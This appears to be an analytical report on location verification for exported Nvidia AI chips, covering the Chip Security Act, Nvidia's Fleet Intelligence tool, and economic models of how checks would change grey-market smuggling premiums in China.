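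Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after six milliseconds, including one millisecond the chip spent signing it. The chip is then within 500 kilometres of the server if the signals travelled at the speed of light in fibre, or within 750 kilometres if they travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the vacuum speed.

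The same reply doesn't show whether the chip is in Johor or Kuala Lumpur, since both are inside the circle. Replies to several servers give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. But cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay, so the overlap is still a region. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond.

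The delay method is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. It is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, but a regulator doesn't need an address to know whether a server left Malaysia for China. The think tank IAPS, which also published the 2023 estimate of smuggling costs, makes this argument in *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one is much weaker evidence of location, because a reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Johor. Regulators would have to repeat the test and use the fastest reply, and they would need trusted servers reasonably close to every legal data centre. Chips that are switched off don't reply, so the test couldn't distinguish the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong from broken chips.

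### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it covered chips in two Commerce Department export categories, 3A090 and 4A090, which contain advanced AI chips and the computers built around them. The bill would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

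The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill's main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable," to verify reliably whether a product has gone to a forbidden destination.

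The bill lets the Commerce Department choose how to check a chip's location. The mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. If the department chose audits alone, the law could come into force without any chip reporting its location.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random and that owners could prepare for a visit they expect. The alleged replicas in the Supermicro case suggest this weakness is real. Signed replies would help because an inspector could use them to check each machine's identity.

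The duty also applies only when a chip moves between countries or owners with the authorities' knowledge, so it would not cover chips already smuggled into China.

As of 5 December 2026, the Act was close to passing but wasn't law. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Scott had not signalled his support before, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

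The defence bill was set to include a location provision, which Faisal describes as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. Negotiators had not yet released the final wording, and the deadline or the list of covered chips could still differ from the March version. If the one-year deadline stays and the president signs the bill at the end of December, the requirement would have to be in place by the end of 2027.

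### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia began offering something similar before any law required it. In December 2025 it announced a monitoring service for data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program that sends measurements from each machine to an outside cloud service. Most of the advertised uses were mundane, such as finding hot spots, failing parts and inconsistent settings. Nvidia stressed that the service was optional and that its chips contained no tracking hardware, "kill switches" or "backdoors."

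By May 2026 the software was generally available, and Nvidia described how owners could view their machines grouped by physical site. The software's location function uses server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). But Nvidia says that attestation, the signed self-reporting the tool depends on, works only on its Blackwell chips (including the B200 and B300) and their successors, Vera Rubin. It does not work on the A100, H100 or H200.

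In November Nvidia moved towards requiring the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their hardware for audits by the Commerce Department's BIS.

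The announcement gave no start date, no list of chips and no penalty for refusing. It also left unclear whether BIS would see the data outside an audit. Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. The companies most likely to install it early are those with the least to hide. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, said his firm would gladly adopt the tool if that helped customers in Malaysia get approval for their orders.

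### What happens when a chip fails the check

The proposals differ most in what happens when a chip fails a location check or does not reply, and this also determines how they could affect grey-market prices.

The mildest design leaves the chip working and only alerts an investigator when it stops confirming that it is where it should be. Grunewald and Fist argued in 2025 that such software would show which exporter and which later owners had handled each missing chip. It would also produce data on the scale of smuggling, which people now estimate from rough models and prices. The weak point is the follow-up, because somebody still has to visit the site. If investigators monitor 100,000 chips and one in a thousand fails the check each month for an innocent reason, they get 100 false leads a month, far too many for the one American officer who covered Southeast Asia in 2025.

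CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales. Otherwise a front company could resell its servers and tell investigators to ask the next owner. CSET also recommends that an independent body, certified by BIS, run the trusted servers, because a chip designer has little commercial interest in discovering that its customers are smugglers.

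Under a second design, owners who can't prove where their chips are could lose repairs, software updates, partner status or the right to buy more hardware. Grunewald and Fist proposed a version requiring foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips were outside China as a condition of importing them. Nvidia's November requirement also fits this design if customers who refuse it lose supply, although the company hasn't said that they will.

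This gives a real cloud company a strong reason to comply, because it will want the next generation of chips, but a front company that plans to close after one large order has much less to lose. Withdrawing support also doesn't change much for the final buyer of a smuggled B300, since Nvidia already refuses to service those machines. Withholding updates could hurt the buyer more, depending on how long old software stays good enough.

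In the third design, the chip slows down or stops unless it has recent proof that it is in a permitted place. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says that methods for restricting where a chip can be used are mature. Only this design directly reduces what the hardware can do in Shenzhen, whether or not anybody investigates. It goes beyond the main requirement in the House committee's text, which concerns verifying a chip's location, not disabling it.

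| Design | Consequence of failing the check | Closest existing example | Main burden on honest owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | An investigator gets a lead | Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool | Installing software, answering queries |
| Tied to benefits | The owner loses support, updates or future supply | Partner status in Southeast Asia | Delayed orders after a false alarm |
| Limits or stops the chip | The hardware slows down or stops | None in Nvidia's chips, according to the company | Lost computing time after a false alarm |

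### Costs and development time

Published judgments of the cost differ mainly in how much of the system they cover. The IAPS paper found that a software-only version would be "feasible and relatively cheap" to put on chips in the near future. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", and the system it prefers needs trusted servers, staff and inspectors as well as software. Nvidia charges nothing for Fleet Intelligence, but data centre staff still have to install it and deal with its alerts.

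A location check would have to cost a lot per chip to matter to buyers. Even $100 a chip would add only $800 to a B300 server, or 0.15 percent of the $550,000 American price. A paperwork problem that held up the server for a month would cost the owner far more, about $11,500 in depreciation, assuming a four-year life. Rudometkin complained to Martin about this kind of burden after the November export rule put Malaysian customers who had already passed screening through "an entirely new layer of compliance."

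False alarms would cost little under the first design and much more under the third. At the June 2026 rent of $5.10 per chip-hour, a server with eight B200s earns about $980 a day. If a network fault wrongly stopped 1,000 of these servers, the owner would lose almost $1 million a day, and customers in the middle of a long computation might lose more. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most of these losses, but diverted chips would also stay fully usable for that much longer.

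Estimates of development time are around a year. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that could be ready in about that time, and the House committee's version of the Act sets the same deadline. CSET proposes letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one. Nvidia made its monitoring service generally available about five months after announcing it, but a tool that willing customers install is easier to build than one that has to work when the chip's owner resists it. A check that needs new circuits would also have to wait for a new chip.

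### The dispute over the checks

Supporters say location data would let BIS send its few investigators where something looks wrong. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said at the hearing on 3 December that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at the same hearing that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

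The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored it, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has a stake in the argument, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Still, Nvidia plans to impose its own version of tracking on customers worldwide, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for its newest chips.

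Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. That is true, and no ping can reveal who is using a chip over the internet. This supports having separate rules on remote access, such as those of November 2026. It is a weaker argument against checking for smuggling, which only requires knowing whether the chip is still in Singapore.

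Nvidia objects most firmly to the third design. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors. He distinguished them from optional software that the customer controls. His security argument is serious, because attackers who gained control of a function meant to stop a smuggled server in Shenzhen could also use it to stop a hospital's server in Ohio. The argument is much weaker against a check that only reports a chip's location. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to worry, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could switch off.

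China makes the same complaint from the buyer's side. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. A year later, when the Act was moving into the defence bill, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it would have a reason to raise security fears even if it didn't fully share them. But a Chinese company with a licensed H200 would still have reason to care whether a foreign government could find or disable the chip.

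None of these checks would stop every smuggler. An attacker with enough money and expertise could fake an approved location, according to a Tech Times report relayed by Voltgrid News. The cost would depend on the attacker's skill and the number of chips. If defeating a check took $5 million of expert work, and the same method worked on every chip of that model, a dealer with 20 servers would pay $250,000 per server, while an organisation with 2,000 would pay $2,500. Unless someone sold the method on, the check would be a much bigger obstacle to brokers than to a large company or a government.

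## How a location check would change the premium

Nobody has yet had to smuggle a chip with a compulsory location check, so this section estimates the effect on prices from assumptions. The examples start with a B300 server bought for $550,000. The total cost of getting it to Shenzhen, including the purchase, is $823,000 if smugglers lose a quarter of their shipments, spend $30,000 per server on handling and want $50,000 for the risk of prison. The examples assume that buyers pay $3 million, the asking price in late November 2026. All other numbers in the examples are also assumptions unless a source is given.

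### A check that only reports

Suppose a smuggler can defeat the check by spending $10 million once on expert work, which he spreads over the servers he moves.

| Servers moved | Added cost per server | Total cost of a delivered server |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $833,000 |
| 200 | $50,000 | $873,000 |
| 50 | $200,000 | $1.02 million |
| 10 | $1 million | $1.82 million |

A large organisation gains an advantage of $190,000 per server over a dealer who sells 50 servers, so the trade may become more concentrated. Each arrest would then reduce supply more, but a few large sellers could find it easier to keep prices high.

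At $3 million a server, even the dealer with ten servers still makes money, because the profit on five covers the $10 million. Scarcity sets the price, so the $10 million reduces the sellers' scarcity rent and leaves the price unchanged.

The check would matter more in a calmer market. If the price were $900,000, a dealer with 50 servers would lose about $123,000 on each and leave the market. The price would then rise, but not above $1.02 million for long, because the dealer could return at that price. The increase would be at most 14 percent, and smaller if the large sellers could expand. In late 2025, when the gap between the Chinese and American prices was only about $71,000, a smuggler would have needed to sell at least 141 servers to recover $10 million, even with no other expenses.

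A small dealer could also leave the check in place and accept that it will expose him. Suppose a front company moves ten servers a month, costs $300,000 to set up, and is run by people who want $2 million for the risk of prison. If investigators take two years to notice the missing servers, those costs come to about $9,600 a server. If the check exposes the company after three months, they come to $76,700 a server, or $143,000 if the chance of prison also doubles. A dealer with 50 servers would rather pay that than $200,000 a server for his share of the expert work. He might also rent the method from its developer. Either way, small dealers would be at less of a disadvantage than the table implies.

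Reports could raise the price much more by reducing the number of servers that arrive. If suppliers cut off each front company after its first missing batch, and arrivals fell by a fifth, the price would rise 56 percent, assuming a demand elasticity of 0.5. A $3 million server would then cost about $4.7 million, and the remaining sellers would collect the increase.

Avellar argues that the costs the near-term methods impose on smugglers compound when regulators use them together, while conceding that smugglers could evade any one method and that most rely partly on trusting the exporter or owner. According to Martin, Nvidia plans to combine checks by requiring its location software and continuing to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

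### A check tied to support and future supply

The second design, in which an owner who fails the check loses support or new hardware, affects some sellers much more than others. A real cloud company might expect to earn $50 million from Nvidia servers it has yet to buy. If diverting 100 servers carries a 50 percent chance of losing that business, the company needs an extra $250,000 per server to make the risk worthwhile. A front company that plans to close after one order needs nothing extra. Unless suppliers refuse to sell to front companies, these companies will take over the trade and the cost of diversion will hardly change.

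Buyers might still pay less. If going without software updates reduced a server's value by 10 percent, a buyer's maximum price would fall from $3 million to $2.7 million.

### A check that can stop the chip

A chip that may stop working in Shenzhen is worth less there. If a server is worth V with a full working life, and the buyer expects it to work for a share q of that life, the most he will pay is:

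M = q × V

With V at $3 million and q at one half, M is $1.5 million. The premium over the American price falls from 445 to 173 percent, even though enforcement is much tighter.

The check doesn't need to be very reliable to have this effect. The next table assumes that a server would otherwise last 48 months, that each month is worth the same to the buyer, and that a stopped server is worthless.

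| Chance of stopping each month | Expected months of work | Most a buyer will pay | Premium over $550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | $3 million | 445% |
| 1% | 38 | $2.39 million | 335% |
| 3.4% | 24 | $1.49 million | 171% |
| 5% | 18 | $1.14 million | 108% |
| 10% | 10 | $0.62 million | 13% |

The trade stops when M, the price a buyer would pay, falls below the cost of a delivered server, which is the purchase price plus the diversion cost. If that cost is $823,000, the trade stops when buyers expect a server to last less than 27 percent of its normal life, or about 13 months. A 7.4 percent chance each month that the server will stop working is enough. At the June 2026 price of $1.18 million, the trade would have stopped once buyers expected less than 70 percent of a normal life, because there was much less scarcity rent to absorb the loss.

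The price falls in this way only while sellers are earning rent. If competition had already pushed it down to $823,000, sellers couldn't go lower. Buyers who valued a checked server at less than that would drop out and the others would pay the same as before, so the check's effect would be visible only in the number of sales.

Halving a server's life may not halve its value, because chips earn the most when they are new. If monthly earnings fall in a straight line to zero over four years, the first two years bring in 75 percent of the total, and the buyer would still pay $2.25 million. But a server that might stop in the middle of a long training run is more disruptive than one with a known end date.

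The value of its parts also sets a minimum price for a smuggled server. Gamers Nexus found Chinese repair shops salvaging components from the dead circuit boards of banned Nvidia cards and rebuilding the cards by hand. A shop could strip the memory, processors and power supplies from a server the check had disabled, but the eight accelerators, which make up most of the server's price, would be very hard to reuse if the check is built into them.

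### What happened when phones could lock

Phone makers have already tried to make stolen phones worthless. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops anyone from reactivating a lost or stolen iPhone without the owner's account details. In the following year, iPhone thefts fell by half in London, by 40 percent in San Francisco and by a quarter in New York, according to MacRumors (2015).

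Other crime was falling as well. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reported that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell 22 percent between 2013 and 2014. If iPhone thefts had only followed that trend, there would have been 78 in 2014 for every 100 in 2013, but there were 60. The lock therefore reduced iPhone thefts by at most about 23 percent, unless it also lowered the overall figure.

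A comparison of brands supports the same conclusion. *Stop thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (Civil Service Quarterly, 2014) reports that the theft rate for Apple phones in London went from about double Samsung's to about one and a half times Samsung's in the 100 days after the lock's release. In San Francisco, thefts of Apple phones fell 38 percent and thefts of Samsung phones rose 12 percent, but Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, gave the increase little weight because so few Samsungs were stolen.

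In England and Wales, the share of phone owners who had a phone stolen fell from 1.7 to 1.2 percent between two yearly crime surveys. The Behavioural Insights Team thought the locks had probably played a significant part, but said in *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016) that this was impossible to know for certain. Apple's share of stolen phones in London rose slightly, from 56 to 58.8 percent, though Samsung had also introduced a lock by then.

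Results elsewhere were worse. A Wall Street Journal comparison of four American cities, reported by Commsrisk, found that iPhone thefts in Seattle rose 32 percent after the lock appeared. Almost two years later, thefts were down significantly in San Francisco and Oakland but back at their old level in Austin and Seattle. IT Business Edge's *The Smartphone Kill Switch Evolves* gives two possible reasons: thieves wanted the parts, and they expected many owners to have left the lock off.

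Car theft provides better evidence of cause. The European Union required new cars to have an immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key, so whether a car had one depended largely on the year it was made. The economists van Ours and Vollaard used that difference to estimate that the devices halved the risk of car theft in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. Their estimate allows for thieves who switched to older cars without the device.

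Phone locks reduced the resale price. In Shenzhen, where many smuggled chips are also sold, locked iPhones reportedly fetch about 30 percent of the price of unlocked ones (AppleInsider, *How stolen and locked iPhones are being broken down in China*). Apple (2025) acknowledged that thieves will probably strip a locked phone for parts, and it has extended the lock to batteries, displays and face sensors to make those parts worth less too.

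A 70 percent discount didn't end the trade in stolen phones, because a phone costs a thief nothing. Chip smugglers have to buy their hardware, so a discount that large would hurt them far more. If servers stopped by the check also sold for 30 percent of the working price, they would have fetched about $353,000 in June 2026, well below the $550,000 that the hardware cost. The check would be least effective when the shortage was worst, because prices would be highest then. If a working server sold for $3 million, a stopped one would fetch $900,000, and smuggling would still be barely profitable.

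London also shows how a lock can lose its effect. Reported phone thefts there rose from 64,000 in 2023 to 80,000 in 2024, ten years after the lock was introduced, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The police told the committee that thieves wrap phones in foil to block signals and that about three-quarters of stolen phones go abroad. British networks' system for blocking stolen phones covers only about 10 percent of the world's operators.

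The Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* describes a sample of 4,177 stolen iPhones. Seventy percent had the lock on and 84 percent later connected to Apple's network, so at least 54 percent did both. Some of these phones may have contacted Apple while still locked, but the police concluded that thousands of stolen phones were in use abroad.

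A location check would work better if chips needed new permission every few weeks than if they stopped only when ordered to, because a data centre can block the order by disconnecting from the internet. A disconnected chip that needed permission would still stop when its permission expired. However, this kind of check would also wrongly stop more chips that belong to honest owners.

Phone thefts in London have since fallen, from 81,439 in 2024 to 71,867 in 2025, and by a further 19 percent in the first eight months of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London*. The police give significant credit to sharing data with Apple, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026). But they were also running a two-year campaign against phone thieves, which Carey (2026) describes in *Apple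 global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’*, and they arrested more than 700 people in September 2026. Location checks on chips would probably come with new export rules and prosecutions, and their effect would be just as hard to separate from a simple fall in smuggling.

### Where buyers would go instead

Buyers who distrust checked chips would first look for older models such as the H200, which Nvidia's signed location reports don't cover. By the processing measure in the November 2026 rule, a B300 server is at least 1.9 times as powerful as an H200 server. If buyers cared only about processing power and valued an unchecked B300 server at $3 million, they would pay up to $1.58 million for an unchecked H200 server. That is more than they would pay for a checked B300 server they expected to work half as long as an unchecked one.

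The October quote for an H200 server was only about $900,000, so its price would have plenty of room to rise. A location check could raise the premium on H200s while halving the premium on B300s. The effect would fade as old servers wore out, unless Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would add a large supply of chips without the check and push both prices down.

Renting would also limit what buyers pay, since a location check doesn't prevent remote use and the November rule still allows some of it without a licence. At the June rent of $5.10 per chip-hour, renting eight B200s continuously for four years costs $1.43 million. A company that could still rent at that rate would have little reason to pay $1.5 million, plus electricity, for a server that might stop working.

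Chinese chips are the third alternative. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese makers had 41 percent of the country's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, and that Nvidia's share had fallen from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. As Chinese chips improve, buyers will pay less for any smuggled Nvidia server, with or without a location check. If the B300 premium falls after a check is introduced, better chips from Huawei could therefore be the cause.

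### Comparing chips with and without the check

The best measure of the check's effect would be the price difference in China between two comparable chips, one with the check and one without. A rise in Chinese demand or a blockade at customs affects both prices, so most of its effect cancels out. The difference should be a percentage, because the same loss of working life costs a buyer three times as much when servers sell for $3 million as when they sell for $1 million.

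Nvidia has already created a similar pair of products. In 2021 it added a limiter to some gaming cards that halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum (AnandTech, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). The cards were otherwise the same. That September, one participant in the forum thread *LHR and Scalper Pricing* (bavor, kraade and Channel_4, 2021) wrote that used RTX 3080s without the limiter could sell for $600 more than new ones with it.

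The difference didn't last. Another anonymous forum user, legcramp, later found no gap for the RTX 3080 and a gap of about $100 for a cheaper model, and thought that demand specifically for the unlimited cards had disappeared. Ethereum was then preparing to end mining. Miners had also found ways around the limiter. One recovered 70 to 74 percent of full speed and another mined a different currency, according to PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. These are a few people's impressions, but they show that a price gap can close because people get around a restriction or because they no longer want the restricted use.

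The H200 and the B300 are the obvious pair of AI chips to compare, but they differ too much to compare directly. The usual correction would be to divide their price ratio in China by their ratio in the United States. In autumn 2026, a B300 server in China cost about 3.3 times as much as an H200 server, based on quotes of $3 million and $900,000 made a month apart. The American ratio was about 1.9, assuming an H200 server costs the same as an H100 server did in 2024. The correction would therefore suggest that a check had raised the B300's value by about 75 percent, when no check was yet compulsory. Researchers who use this pair would have to record the ratio before the check arrives and study only the change.

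Two B300 servers, one exported before the requirement and one after, would be a better pair. They perform the same, so the price comparison needs correcting only for age and support. Suppose that a year-old unchecked server sells for $1.8 million and a new one with the check sells for $1.5 million, or 17 percent less. The older server has used up a quarter of a four-year life, so it would sell for about $2.4 million new. If the checked server's price includes a reseller's repair contract worth $60,000, its hardware sells for $1.44 million. The corrected discount is 40 percent, which implies that buyers expect the checked server to do about 60 percent as much useful work as an unchecked one.

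This comparison could understate the discount, because B300s already support signed reports and Nvidia could add a stricter check to older machines through an update. Owners of diverted servers could refuse the update, but cautious buyers might still pay less for those servers.

| Corrected price of checked servers | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Much lower than unchecked | Buyers expect the check to stop or limit the hardware |
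| Lower at first, then equal | A way round the check has spread, or buyers no longer need what it blocks |
| The same from the start | Buyers expect normal use, because the check only reports or has already been defeated |
| Higher than unchecked | The corrections have missed a difference in performance, age or support |
| None on sale, while unchecked servers still sell | Checked servers are worth less than they cost to deliver, or sellers think them too risky |

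Servers with and without a location check could sell for the same price in China even if the check made smuggling harder. A server that only reports its location works as well in Shenzhen as one that doesn't, and no buyer will pay extra because it was harder to smuggle. The higher cost of smuggling would widen the price gap across the border or reduce the number of new servers arriving. If sellers were earning large rents, it might only reduce their profits.

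Researchers would also have to verify that the two servers were what the dealer said. If checked servers sold at a large discount, a dealer could make several hundred thousand dollars by passing one off as unchecked, and the buyer might not find out until it stopped working. Short rentals would be a useful second source of prices. A customer who rents by the week loses little if the server stops working, so checked and unchecked servers should rent for nearly the same amount even if their sale prices differ widely. If the rents differed as much as the sale prices, the cause would more likely be speed, age or service than fear of the check.
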